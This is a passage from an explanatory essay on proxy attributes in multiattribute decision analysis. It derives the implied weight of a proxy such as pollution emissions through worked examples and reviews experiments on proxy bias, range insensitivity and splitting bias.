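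It's hard to say how much damage these biases do in real decision analyses. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite evidence from physical and social measurements, so applying it to a council valuing levels of disruption takes some extrapolation. However, the precautions take little effort, and most are worth taking for other reasons.

### A rough direct scale or a precise proxy

After all this work, the scale has only five levels and some arbitrary cutoffs. A skeptical engineer might suggest using the project's length in weeks instead. Length is easy to predict and understand, and it distinguishes between plans that the scale would rate as equal.

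But the number of weeks is a bad proxy for disruption here. Working day and night would take 5 weeks, relining 6, daytime digging with the street closed 10, tunneling 16, and digging in stages 20. By this measure, working day and night is the best plan, although it is the worst for residents. Tunneling ranks fourth, although residents would prefer it to everything except relining. Measuring the weeks more accurately wouldn't help, because the count would still leave out when the crew works and whether cars can get through.

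If every plan used the same method and the same working hours, the number of weeks would probably track disruption closely and might be a better measure than five coarse levels. An analyst who uses a proxy should record what it leaves out. The Department of Energy's 1998 standard called it especially important to identify and document how a surrogate measure differs from the objective it represents. For the water main, the analyst would tell the council that a shorter project may mean work at night.

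## How much weight does a proxy deserve?

An analyst who uses a proxy must give it a weight. Suppose an environment minister is choosing a pollution control plan for a power plant. She cares about cost and illness, but the plans list only their cost and the emissions they allow. If she has already decided how much money avoiding a case of illness is worth, and a health scientist has estimated how many cases the emissions cause, she can calculate the weight on emissions from those two figures. This is the proxy's implied weight, and giving the proxy any more weight than this is overweighting it.

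### Deriving the implied weight

Call the cost c, the number of cases Y and the emissions e. If the minister knew the number of cases, the additive model would give each plan the value:

V = w_c v_c(c) + w_Y v_Y(Y)

She knows only the emissions, and any level of emissions could lead to many different numbers of cases. Under expected utility theory, which Fischer and colleagues used as their standard for judging overweighting, she should average the value over those possibilities, counting each in proportion to its probability. She knows the cost, so only the second term needs an average:

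V(c, e) = w_c v_c(c) + w_Y E[v_Y(Y) | e]

The expression E[v_Y(Y) | e] is the average value of the illness outcome when emissions are e. Now hold the cost fixed and cut emissions from the highest level to the lowest. The first term stays the same, and the total rises by:

w_Y × (E[v_Y(Y) | e_low] − E[v_Y(Y) | e_high])

This is the implied weight before rescaling. The part in parentheses is the swing, or how far the proxy moves the objective's value on its 0-to-1 scale. The analyst then divides the implied weight and w_c each by their total so that the weights sum to 1 again.

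### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Costs run from $0 to $100 million, with a weight of 0.4, and illness runs from 0 to 10,000 cases, with a weight of 0.6. Both value functions are straight lines. Preventing all 10,000 cases is therefore worth 1.5 times as much as saving $100 million, so the minister values preventing each case at $15,000.

The health scientist expects 7,000 cases at high emissions and 4,000 at low emissions. The average value of the illness outcome therefore rises by 0.3, from 0.3 to 0.6. The unscaled weight on emissions is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Dividing the two unscaled weights by their sum, 0.4 + 0.18, gives weights of 0.31 for emissions and 0.69 for cost.

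Suppose the minister instead reasons that emissions are there to represent illness, and carries the 0.6 over. The ratio of emissions to cost is then 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, when it should be 0.18 to 0.4, or 0.45. She overweights emissions against cost by a factor of 3.3. (Comparing 0.6 with 0.31 makes the error look smaller, because rescaling also changes the weight on cost.)

One plan would make the full cut for $80 million. It would prevent an expected 3,000 cases, which is worth $45 million to her, so she should reject it.

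| | Do nothing | Full cut for $80 million |
|---|---|---|
| Value using expected illness | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 | 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44 |
| Value using emissions with the weight carried over | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.40 | 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.68 |

With the carried-over weight, she accepts the plan and loses the equivalent of $35 million. That weight makes her willing to pay up to $150 million for the full cut, or $50,000 a case. No plan costs more than $100 million, so she would accept a full cut at any price on the list.

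### When the objective's weight is the right one

Carrying the weight over is correct when the proxy's range moves the objective across its whole range. That would require 10,000 cases for certain at high emissions and none at low emissions. The swing would then be 1, and emissions would deserve the full 0.6. With any weaker link, the carried-over weight is too high, and the factor by which it is too high is 1 divided by the swing:

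| Expected cases that the full cut prevents | Implied weight after rescaling | Worth of the full cut | Overweighting if 0.6 is carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.60 | $150 million | None |
| 6,000 | 0.47 | $90 million | 1.7 times |
| 3,000 | 0.31 | $45 million | 3.3 times |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | $15 million | 10 times |

Someone who carries weights over will never underweight a proxy like emissions, as long as it matters only through illness, because the swing cannot exceed 1.

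The minister could also have avoided the error by setting the illness weight for a narrower range. If she had considered only the difference between 4,000 and 7,000 cases, she would have given illness a weight of 0.31, which she could safely have applied to the proxy. Proxy bias resembles range insensitivity in that she uses a weight suited to a change of 10,000 cases for a change of 3,000. The proxy makes this harder to notice because its scale is in tons.

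A badly wrong weight sometimes does no damage. If one plan is both the cheapest and the cleanest, it wins with any positive weight on emissions. A full cut for $30 million passes with either set of weights.

### Curved links

So far the example has used only two levels of emissions. Suppose high emissions are 50,000 tons a year and low emissions are 10,000. If the first 20,000 tons of the cut prevent 2,400 expected cases and the last 20,000 prevent only 600, the first half of the cut is worth $36 million and the second half $9 million.

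An analyst who draws a straight value function for emissions assigns the same value to each half of the cut. If each half costs $20 million, the minister should make only the first, but no weight on a straight function can justify one half without the other. At the implied weight of 0.31, each half is valued at $22.5 million, so she makes both and loses $11 million on the second.

The solution is to give the value function for emissions the same shape as the link. The midpoint, 30,000 tons, should get a value of 0.8, because reaching it achieves 2,400 of the 3,000 cases. With that curve, the weight of 0.31 is right again. Anyone setting the value function by bisection would have to know this shape, which depends on facts about health, not on their preferences.

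### Risk

With a straight-line utility for illness, only the expected number of cases matters. But a risk-averse minister might regard the ten-thousandth case as worse than the first, since a large outbreak fills the hospitals. Suppose her utility for illness is 1 − (Y/10,000)², and she still values avoiding all 10,000 cases at $150 million and is neutral about financial risk. In each row below, the full cut lowers expected cases from 7,000 to 4,000. Where the table gives two numbers, they are equally likely.

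| Cases at high emissions | Cases at low emissions | Swing | Worth of the full cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 4,000 | 0.33 | $49.5 million |
| 4,000 or 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.42 | $63 million |
| 7,000 | 0 or 8,000 | 0.17 | $25.5 million |

The cut in emissions is worth more when it removes the chance of a very large outbreak and less when it leaves a wide spread of outcomes. To find the implied weight, the analyst therefore needs the whole distribution of cases at each level of emissions, not just the average.

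Baecher (1975), in *Comments on Decision Objectives and Attributes for the Nuclear Siting Study*, raised this problem about radiation. The study's planners had to combine r, the dose from a facility's continual release, with c, the uncertain dose from an accident. Avenhaus, Häfele and McGrath had proposed measures of "burden" that added r to the expected accidental dose. Baecher objected that the expected utility of the total dose, E[u(r + c)], does not generally equal the utility of the expected total dose, u(r + E[c]). A certain dose of 1 unit and a 1% chance of 100 units have the same expected dose, but a person may have good reason to prefer one of them. Baecher also thought that the two kinds of release translate differently into illness and death, so he recommended combining them only after assessing their utilities.

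The implied weight binds only someone who accepts expected utility theory, which is open to dispute. *On neutrality of preferences on acts with respect to use of proxy outcomes* (1989) cautions that in theories of choice other than Savage's, the classic version of expected utility with personal probabilities, replacing complicated outcomes with simpler ones that a person finds equally desirable can change which act she prefers. The paper calls these replacements proxies, although they are not indirect measures. The derivation above similarly replaces a spread of possible cases with one average value.

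### Other causes of illness

Traffic and smoking would still make people ill if the plant closed, which is partly why 4,000 cases remain at low emissions. The forecast already includes these causes, and the minister can ignore them when choosing a plan if none of the plans affects them.

Causes of illness other than the plant's emissions matter when a plan changes them. Suppose filters would make the full cut in emissions for $40 million, and cleaner fuel would make it for $35 million. The fuel has to arrive by truck, and the trucks' exhaust, which the plant's figures omit, causes 1,000 extra cases of illness. Judged by the plant's emissions alone, the fuel is better by $5 million. The cut is worth $45 million, so the filters are worth $5 million more than they cost. The extra illness reduces the fuel's benefit by $15 million, so the fuel is worth $5 million less than it costs. The formula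 works only if the minister, knowing a plan's emissions, would forecast the same amount of illness whichever plan produced them.

The forecast also has to cover what happens when someone *changes* emissions. Suppose the health scientist got her figures by comparing towns, and found 7,000 cases where emissions were high and 4,000 where they were low. If 2,000 of the 3,000 extra cases occur because the residents of the dirtier towns are older, cutting emissions prevents only 1,000. The implied weight falls from 0.31 to 0.13, and the most the minister should pay for the full cut falls from $45 million to $15 million. Medical researchers face the same problem when they measure a biomarker instead of deaths. Patients with a better reading may live longer, but a drug that improves the reading won't necessarily extend their lives.

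A correlation that isn't causal is good enough for some decisions. A health service choosing where to open a clinic wants to find the towns with the most illness. High emissions help it find them even if age explains most of the difference in illness between towns, because the service isn't deciding whether to change the emissions.

### One proxy for several objectives

Emissions also cause haze. If the minister values the improvement in the view from the full cut at $10 million, the cut is worth $55 million in total, and emissions deserve a larger weight than illness alone would justify. In general, a proxy's unscaled weight is the sum, over the objectives it affects, of each objective's weight times the proxy's swing on that objective.

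A proxy can lead the analyst to count the same benefit twice. Suppose the analyst adds the health scientist's forecast to the model as a separate attribute, expected cases of illness. The weight on emissions should then reflect only the $10 million benefit from less haze. If the analyst leaves that weight unchanged, the full cut appears to be worth $100 million, with $45 million from the illness attribute and $55 million from emissions. The $80 million plan then looks worthwhile, although its real benefits are $55 million.

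Two attributes can depend on the same physical release without double counting if they measure different effects. Baecher separated the highest radiation dose that any member of the public receives, which he connected with equity, from the total dose across the population, which he connected with efficiency. A release that falls mostly on one village may be much worse in terms of the highest dose than the total dose, and a decision maker may care about both.

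The minister may also care about emissions themselves. *Preferences, Proxies, and Rationality* argues that ideal instrumental rationality permits an agent to be concerned with a proxy instead of what it stands for. On that view, she need not be making a mistake if she gives emissions more than their implied weight. The analyst can check by asking the minister what she would pay for a cut that she knew would prevent no illness or haze. If she would pay $20 million, low emissions are a fundamental objective for her, and the extra weight is justified. If she would pay nothing, the standard derived here applies.

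### Plans designed around the proxy

A forecast based on the current plans may be wrong for new ones. If the government starts paying the plant for each ton of pollution it removes, the engineers will look for the cheapest tons to remove, which might be coarse dust that makes few people ill. The old estimate of 3,000 cases would then be too high, because it came from plans that cut every pollutant together. The implied weight depends on how people produce the change in the proxy as well as on the size of the change.

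In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines what happens when someone maximizes a proxy, using a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built to study AI alignment. In one example, the true utility is happiness plus beauty, x + y, but the proxy measures only happiness. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. The best attainable state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of about 6.64. Maximizing happiness alone raises it to about 4.25 but reduces beauty to zero, so the total is also about 4.25.

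Whether this is harmful depends on the starting point. Someone who starts with 3 of each, a total of 6, ends up worse off, while someone who starts with 2 of each, a total of 4, ends up slightly better off, though still far from the best state. Neth uses this to criticize Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account, which shows that pursuing the proxy does harm only if something it omits can fall far enough.

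Maximizing a proxy can also be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x + y cannot exceed 5. Moving a unit from x to y always raises true utility, so the state with the highest proxy is also the best overall. In the happiness example, raising happiness gains more than it loses only up to a point, because each further unit of happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last.

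### Two judgments in one answer

The minister's analyst could skip the health forecast and ask her how much she would pay for the full cut in emissions, but she would then have to both infer the effects on health and judge their value. Fischer and colleagues credit Keeney and Raiffa with the argument that such inferences may be too complex for people to judge consistently, which would bias the utilities an analyst obtains.

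A single figure also doesn't show the reasons behind it. Suppose one minister would pay $45 million because she expects the cut to prevent 3,000 cases and values each at $15,000. A colleague gives the same figure because he expects it to prevent 1,000 cases and values each at $45,000. If a new study supports the estimate of 1,000, she should lower her figure to $15 million and he should keep his. An analyst who recorded only the $45 million can't tell which minister should change their figure.

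Baecher saw signs of this in radiation standards. National standards changed as scientists learned more about the effects of exposure, but he doubted that people's feelings about illness and death had changed nearly as much. He concluded that preferences about doses depend more than preferences about illness and death on when the analyst asks and how much the person has learned about the subject. Before being asked about doses, a decision maker would need training in what a dose does to people. Baecher advised assessing utilities for illness and death and using probabilities to connect them to exposure. If that proved impossible, or if the decision maker already had a feeling for what exposure meant, he accepted asking about exposure directly.

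Other proxies require even more inference. For damage to an ecosystem, Baecher suggested starting with an entropy index of species diversity, which is computed from each species' share of the population. He conceded that such measures may mean nothing to a decision maker. To say what a rise of 0.2 in the index is worth, she would have to infer what had happened to the animals and plants, then consider whether she cared.

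Separating the inference from the value judgment doesn't guarantee a better answer, since a poor forecast can be worse than an experienced person's intuition. In simulations, *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* found less error when the decision maker first predicted her objectives from the attributes and then weighted the objectives, except when there were few objectives and few attributes. The minister has only two of each, so the case for separating the steps here depends less on accuracy than on being able to check each step.

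Keeney and Raiffa's argument also doesn't establish the direction of the error. A minister who finds the inference too hard might guess too few cases, and so underweight emissions, as easily as she might guess too many. To predict that she will overweight them, we must also assume something about what she does instead of the inference, such as carrying over the weight she gives to illness. To test this prediction, Fischer and colleagues needed to know what the same people would trade for lower emissions and for less illness, so they asked about both in their 1987 experiment, which also used pollution control.

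## What did the 1987 experiment find?

Each participant made two sets of utility assessments about pollution control. In one set, an outcome consisted of a cost and a level of illness from pollution. In the other, it consisted of a cost and a level of emissions, an indirect measure of the illness. Fischer and colleagues found that nearly everyone gave emissions more weight than expected utility theory prescribes.

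### Why each person answered twice

Suppose the environment minister had taken part, and her answers about cost and illness gave illness a weight of 0.6 and cost a weight of 0.4. Together with a forecast of illness at each level of emissions, those answers determine the implied weight on emissions, which was 0.31 in the earlier example. If her answers about emissions give emissions a weight of 0.6 instead, she has contradicted herself, regardless of how much weight anyone else would give illness.

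The researchers needed each participant's answers about both illness and emissions to tell whether she had made a mistake. If two participants would each pay up to $60 million for the full cut in emissions, which prevents 3,000 cases of illness, they are both offering $20,000 a case. If one values preventing a case at $15,000 and the other at $30,000, that offer is too high for the first and too low for the second. If one group had answered only about illness and another only about emissions, the researchers could have compared the group averages, but they couldn't have found that nearly every participant had the bias.

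People's answers also vary randomly from one occasion to the next. Random variation alone would have made some participants overweight emissions and others underweight them. *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* describes another experiment on air pollution policy, in which participants considered the cost to consumers, illness and deaths. Their direct assessments of outcomes were quite reliable and stable over two weeks. This makes it less likely that the 1987 result was noise, although answers about a proxy may be less stable than answers about illness or deaths. Stable answers can also be wrong, since someone may use the same bad shortcut each time.

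### What the bias cost

Fischer and colleagues describe the bias as large and report that it caused a substantial loss of expected utility in a simulated policy decision. Their abstract includes no figures for either result and no information on how many people took part, who they were, or how they learned what emissions do to health.

A simulation of this kind could pick a plan using a participant's weight on emissions, then use her answers about illness to calculate how much better she could have done. The plans below are invented. The minister values each case at $15,000, but her weight of 0.6 on emissions implies a value of $50,000.

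| Plan | Cost | Cases prevented | Net benefit at $15,000 a case | Net benefit at $50,000 a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Small cut | $5 million | 1,000 | $10 million | $45 million |
| Medium cut | $18 million | 2,000 | $12 million | $82 million |
| Full cut | $45 million | 3,000 | $0 | $105 million |

She chooses the full cut, although the medium cut would be worth $12 million more to her. But if the full cut cost $80 million, its net benefit at $50,000 a case would fall to $70 million. She would then choose the medium cut and lose nothing, even though her weight on emissions would be just as wrong. The loss in the 1987 simulation must likewise have depended partly on which policies were compared using participants' weights.

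### Three models of the mistake

To explain the bias, Fischer and colleagues developed three models of how people might judge a proxy, which they called best guess, worst case and relative importance. They describe only the third in the abstract, so the first two are reconstructed here from the models' names. The numbers are again invented.

In the best guess model, the minister treats the most likely number of cases at each level of emissions as certain. In the worst case model, she treats the highest possible number as certain. Either way, she thinks about illness but considers only one outcome at each level, when she should average over all of them.

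On the relative importance model, she relies on her general attitude toward health and money rather than working out how much money she would give up for a particular cut in emissions. In the simplest version, which is also a reconstruction, she thinks of emissions as the health attribute and gives them the 0.6 she gave illness.

The table applies the models to two possible forecasts. Both average 7,000 cases at high emissions and 4,000 at low emissions, and the minister's value function for illness is a straight line, so the implied weight is 0.31 for both forecasts.

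| | Illness uncertain at high emissions | Illness uncertain at low emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Cases at high emissions | 5,000 (60% chance) or 10,000 (40%) | 7,000 |
| Cases at low emissions | 4,000 | 2,000 (60% chance) or 7,000 (40%) |
| Implied weight | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Best guess | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Worst case | 0.47 | 0 |
| Relative importance | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With the first forecast, the most likely outcomes are 5,000 cases with no cut and 4,000 with the full cut. A minister who goes by her best guess therefore acts as if the full cut prevented only 1,000 cases, and gives emissions too little weight. With the second forecast, she acts as if it prevented 5,000, and gives them too much. A minister who goes by the worst case makes the opposite errors. She acts as if the cut prevented 6,000 cases with the first forecast and none with the second, where 7,000 cases could still occur at low emissions.

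If the forecast were 7,000 and 4,000 cases for certain, the best guess and worst case models would both give the correct weight of 0.31. The relative importance model would still give 0.60, because the minister never uses the forecast in that model.

### Why the relative importance model won

Fischer and colleagues report that the results strongly favored the relative importance model, though their abstract doesn't explain which comparisons decided it. The direction of the bias is one piece of evidence. Carrying the weight over never underweights emissions, so this model predicts errors in only one direction, while the other two predict errors in either direction, depending on the forecast.

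But this evidence wouldn't be enough if every participant saw the same forecast. With the second forecast above, everyone who went by their best guess would also overweight emissions. To separate the models, a researcher would have to look at the size of each person's error. With that forecast, if someone gives illness a weight of 0.8, the best guess model predicts a weight of about 0.67 on emissions, while the simple relative importance model predicts 0.8. If someone gives illness 0.3, the predictions are about 0.18 and 0.3. A close match between each person's weights on emissions and illness would be hard to explain with best guesses.

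The result also changes how to understand Keeney and Raiffa's warning that proxies require overly complex inferences. In the best guess and worst case models, people attempt the inference but simplify it. If the relative importance model is right, people mostly skip the inference, so a simpler forecast would help only if it also prompted them to use it.

Carrying the weight over does more harm when the link is weaker, so the average bias in the experiment would partly reflect the link the researchers chose. An analyst couldn't use it to decide how far to correct the weight on a different proxy.

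Montibeller and von Winterfeldt classify proxy bias as a "psychophysically-based" error, in which people map a physical stimulus onto the wrong response, as when they underestimate a large size. But the explanation best supported by the 1987 experiment, that people set a weight by general importance, looks more like what they call a strategy-based error, in which a person uses a poor method of thinking. The difference matters because they expect strategy-based errors to be easier to correct, yet they list proxy bias among the errors that are difficult to correct.

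### Equal weights can still be biased

That table also describes the bias in a misleading way. According to Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, "Proxy attributes receive larger weights than the respective fundamental objectives." The 1987 claim was that proxies receive larger weights than expected utility theory prescribes. The minister shows the difference:

| Weight on illness | Weight on emissions | Larger than the weight on illness? | Larger than the implied weight of 0.31? |
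|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | No | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.31 | No | No |

An analyst who relied on the statement in the table would find a bias only in the first row. In the third row, the minister has noticed that emissions are an imperfect guide to illness and has reduced their weight, but not by enough. With weights of 0.5 each, she treats the full cut as worth $100 million, when it is worth $45 million to her.

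The statement also conflicts with the simple version of the relative importance model, in which people carry the objective's weight over to the proxy, so the two weights are equal. If the proxy regularly received a larger weight, that would need further explanation, such as a special dislike of pollution.

The correct weight for a proxy can even be larger than the weight for one of its objectives. Suppose the full cut also saved farmers $120 million in crop damage, and the minister valued this as much as any other $120 million. The cut would then be worth $165 million to her, and the correct weight for emissions against cost would be 0.62, slightly more than the 0.6 that illness received. Comparing the two weights would wrongly suggest a bias.

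Later in the article, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt write that an objective is overweighted when it is measured by a proxy instead of a fundamental attribute. This is closer to the 1987 finding if "overweighted" means the objective gets more weight than it should. But a reader could also take it to mean the weight is higher than it would be on a direct scale, which repeats the table's mistake. A researcher repeating the experiment would need to know which is meant, because equal weights on illness and emissions would confirm the original finding but contradict the misstatement.

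### Other possible explanations

Asking the same person about both illness and emissions can bias the second answer. Someone who has just given illness a weight of 0.6 may repeat that number for emissions, or start from it and adjust too little. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list the second habit, anchoring, as a separate bias. Anchoring would make the weights similar even for someone who would have used the forecast if asked only about emissions.

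Having half the participants judge emissions first would help separate the explanations. Those participants would have no earlier weight on illness to repeat, so if they overweighted emissions just as much, anchoring on that weight couldn't be the cause. In their abstract, Fischer and colleagues call the assessments about illness the first set and those about emissions the second, but they don't say whether everyone completed them in that order.

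The comparison also depends on what participants believed about the health effects of emissions. If the researchers forecast that the full cut would prevent 3,000 cases, but the minister thought it would prevent 6,000, she would be right, given that belief, to give emissions a weight of 0.47. The researchers would record this as overweighting, although her only possible mistake was about how many cases the cut would prevent.

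The minister might also think that emissions do harm besides illness. Air pollution also kills people, and *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* treats deaths as a separate attribute. If she would pay $30 million to prevent the deaths that the full cut prevents, on top of the $45 million for illness, emissions deserve a weight of 0.43. If the calculation included only illness, she would appear to overweight emissions relative to cost by a factor of 1.7.

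Beliefs like these could make nearly everyone appear biased in the same direction. They are a less convincing explanation if each person's weight on emissions was close to her weight on illness, because her beliefs about deaths and other harm would have to make up almost exactly the difference. A more direct test would have been to ask participants how many cases they expected at each level of emissions and whether they had considered any other effects.

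The relative importance model may also apply to the answers about illness. The minister might give illness a weight of 0.6 because she thinks health matters somewhat more than money, without considering that the scales run to 10,000 cases and $100 million. Her first answer then wouldn't be a careful tradeoff either. The two sets of answers would also agree if her weight on emissions were correct and each case were worth $50,000 to her. In that case, her weight on illness should have been 0.83, and the full cut in the table of plans would have been the right choice.

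There is still good reason to trust the answers about illness more. Participants cared about illness for its own sake in this decision, and they could judge it directly, without guessing what emissions do to health. But the finding that people contradict themselves holds even if those answers are wrong, whereas the calculation of lost utility depends on their being correct.

The experiment covered only one kind of decision and one proxy. Many people already have strong opinions about pollution and might be less inclined to overweight a proxy they had never thought about.

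## Why do people overweight proxies, and how general is the effect?

If people set weights by how important things seem in general, they should make errors even when every attribute measures its objective directly, because they would not adjust an attribute's weight when its range changed. Researchers have tested for this range insensitivity many times, so the results offer an indirect check on the explanation Fischer and colleagues favored for proxy bias.

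### How far people adjust to a range

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found in *The effect of attribute ranges on weights in multiattribute utility measurements* that people do not change their weights enough when an attribute's range changes. This held for both methods they tested, although a regression procedure, which estimates weights statistically, did better than asking for ratios directly. They also devised an index of range sensitivity, which Monat (2009) uses to compare experiments in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*.

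Let w be an attribute's weight before its range changes, w′ the weight the person gives afterwards, and w* the weight she should give. Write O(w) for w/(1 − w), the ratio of that weight to all the others combined. Then:

index = [O(w′) − O(w)] / [O(w*) − O(w)]

The index is 0 for someone who changes nothing and 1 for someone who adjusts correctly. When the job seeker's salary range grew from $10,000 to $50,000, the correct ratio of the salary weight to the commute weight rose from 1 to 5. If she raises the weight on salary from 0.5 to only 0.6, the ratio rises to 1.5. That is an increase of 0.5 when the correct increase is 4, so her index is about 0.12. The table applies Monat's reported indexes to her decision.

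| Index | Where the figure comes from | Her weight on salary | What she would pay to save a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No adjustment | 0.50 | $1,000 |
| 0.12 | Fischer, direct ratings of importance | 0.60 | $680 |
| 0.34 | Von Nitzsch and Weber, average | 0.70 | $420 |
| 0.62 | Fischer, swing weights | 0.78 | $290 |
| 0.78 | Fischer, best result with tradeoffs | 0.80 | $240 |
| 1 | Correct adjustment | 0.83 | $200 |

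Fischer, who led the 1987 experiment, got his figures from the two experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). The von Nitzsch and Weber figure is less certain because Monat's table gives a range from 0.17 to 0.75 with a mean of 0.34, but the text says their participants typically made about half the required adjustment.

A person with an index of 0.62 can still make the wrong choice. In one of Monat's examples, a buyer gives price an importance of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. Her three cars cost between $15,900 and $16,100, and the cheapest is worst or joint worst on everything else. Because the prices barely differ, the correct weight on price is about 0.18, which makes the most expensive car score highest by a wide margin. With an index of 0.62, the weight falls only to 0.51, and the cheapest car still scores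 highest, by 5.07 points to 4.94.

Monat reviews older experiments that had similar results. In 1976, Levin, Kim and Corry had college students judge other students' performance from midterm and final exam grades, and the weights didn't change with the range of grades. In 1984, Stewart and Ely found that swing weights for pollution control also didn't follow the ranges. They suspected that the weights expressed general attitudes toward the criteria rather than specific tradeoffs. Fischer and colleagues published a similar idea, the relative importance model, three years later.

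A more charitable interpretation is that people have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) reached this conclusion in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, and Monat holds a similar view. The job seeker might be thinking of the salaries and commutes that people like her usually face. Her weights could be right for those ranges, and she may see no reason to change them when a few jobs are added to or removed from the list.

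The evidence on this is mixed. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's own intuitive ranges were no better than the others. But Beattie and Baron found a good deal of range sensitivity in one of their six experiments, after finding none in the other five. That experiment used arbitrary scales of leadership and interpersonal skill, designed so that participants couldn't relate them to anything they knew. Without a familiar range, participants apparently used the one they were given.

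### Why weak proxies should suffer most

Proxy bias differs from range insensitivity because a proxy involves two ranges. The environment minister can respond perfectly to the range in tons while ignoring the range in cases of illness. Suppose she weights emissions 1.5 times as heavily as cost for a cut of 40,000 tons that prevents 3,000 cases, when the correct ratio is 0.45. If the largest possible cut were 20,000 tons and prevented 1,500 cases, the correct ratio would halve to 0.225. If she also halved her ratio, to 0.75, she would have a perfect index but still overweight emissions by a factor of 3.3.

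For a proxy, the range that matters is the swing, or how far the proxy moves the objective's value. Nobody sees the swing unless someone has made a forecast. If the minister responds to the swing as incompletely as people respond to ranges they can see, we can work out how much she will overweight the proxy. Call the swing g and her sensitivity to it s, on the same scale as the index. She starts from her ratio of illness to cost, r, and should reduce it to r × g. She covers only a fraction s of that distance, so her ratio is too high by a factor of:

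[1 − s(1 − g)] / g

| Expected cases that the full cut prevents | Overweighting if s = 0 | If s = 0.34 | If s = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 3,000 | 3.3 times | 2.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 1,000 | 10 times | 6.9 times | 4.4 times |

Whenever sensitivity is below 1, people overweight weaker proxies more than stronger ones. Estimates of the error based on figures from range experiments are probably too low, because participants could see the ranges, while the minister has to infer the swing.

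A researcher could test the prediction by keeping the emissions range fixed and telling one group that the full cut prevents 6,000 cases and another that it prevents 1,000. If the two groups give emissions similar weights, they are ignoring the link between emissions and cases. The charitable interpretation instead predicts that if the minister has in mind an ordinary cut that prevents 1,000 cases, she will underweight an unusually effective one that prevents 3,000. The relative importance model never predicts underweighting in the pollution example, so finding that people underweight strong proxies would be evidence against it.

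### When one objective has several proxies

An analyst may try to make up for a weak proxy by adding another. She might describe each plan by both its emissions and the concentration of the pollutant in nearby towns. This makes splitting bias more likely, because the model now has two attributes that stand for illness.

Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, identified fifteen earlier studies of weighting biases, mostly controlled experiments with students. Five dealt mainly with splitting, and in all the splitting experiments the weights of split and unsplit objectives differed. The bias appeared even when researchers told participants to avoid it. Some students in one experiment treated the task as a calculation exercise and tried to minimize the bias, so the effect may be larger among people who haven't heard of the bias.

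Weber and colleagues (1988, cited by Marttunen and colleagues) connected splitting with range insensitivity. When "illness" is split into asthma attacks and heart attacks, each accounts for only part of the harm. A person who doesn't reduce the weights enough to reflect this gives each part too much, and the total exceeds the weight she gave illness as a whole.

Splitting adds to the error people already make with proxies. Suppose moving both proxies from worst to best prevents 3,500 expected cases, compared with 3,000 for emissions alone, because the air measurements give a little more information about who gets ill. The weight on cost stays at 0.4.

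| How the minister weights the two proxies | Combined weight before rescaling | What she would pay to move both from worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| By the illness they predict | 0.21 | $52.5 million |
| Shares the weight on illness between them | 0.60 | $150 million |
| Shares it, but splitting adds a quarter | 0.75 | $187.5 million |
| Gives each the full weight on illness | 1.20 | $300 million |

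Adding the second proxy should raise the total weight slightly, from 0.18 to 0.21, because the two proxies together predict more than emissions do alone. If the second proxy had only repeated the first in different units, the correct total would have stayed at 0.18, but splitting bias could still have raised the total people assigned.

Many analysts use hierarchical weighting, in which people first weight the broad objectives and then divide each weight among the items below. This stops extra proxies from raising the total in the same way, but it can build proxy bias into the model. The minister gives illness a weight of 0.6 because the first question is about illness itself. The analyst then divides all 0.6 between the proxies, even if they predict illness badly. The procedure avoids this bias only if the first question is about the amount of illness that the proxies' ranges represent.

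### The pull toward equal weights

People may also start with equal weights and adjust them too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) models weighting this way. The model implies that weights end up too close together, which analysts call the equalizing bias.

This can raise or lower a proxy's weight, depending on where the correct weight lies. In the table, the minister and a colleague each judge cost and emissions. The full cut prevents 3,000 cases, and the colleague cares much more about health.

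| | Minister | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on illness | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Implied weight on emissions | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Weight on emissions if pulled halfway to 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Weight on emissions if carried over from illness | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The equalizing bias makes the minister overweight emissions and her colleague underweight them, whereas carrying the weight over makes both overweight emissions. The equalizing bias therefore couldn't explain the near-universal overweighting in the 1987 experiment if a fair number of participants had implied weights above a half. In a model with ten attributes, equal weights would be 0.1 each, so the bias would lower the weight of any proxy whose correct weight is above 0.1.

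Marttunen and colleagues note that most of the evidence for the equalizing bias comes from people dividing money or probabilities, and it is unclear how far this applies to weights. Weber and colleagues did not find even weights in their splitting experiment, where the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest grew considerably as they added objectives.

### Answering an easier question

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed a more general explanation for mental shortcuts in 2002. They argued that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing the switch, and they called this attribute substitution. (An "attribute" here is any property that someone judges, not a scale in a decision model.)

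On this view, relative importance is one kind of substitution, in which the minister uses her general attitude toward health and money in place of the tradeoff. She could have substituted something else, such as her dislike of pollution. These two substitutions are hard to tell apart when the proxy is pollution, because people who care about health usually dislike pollution too.

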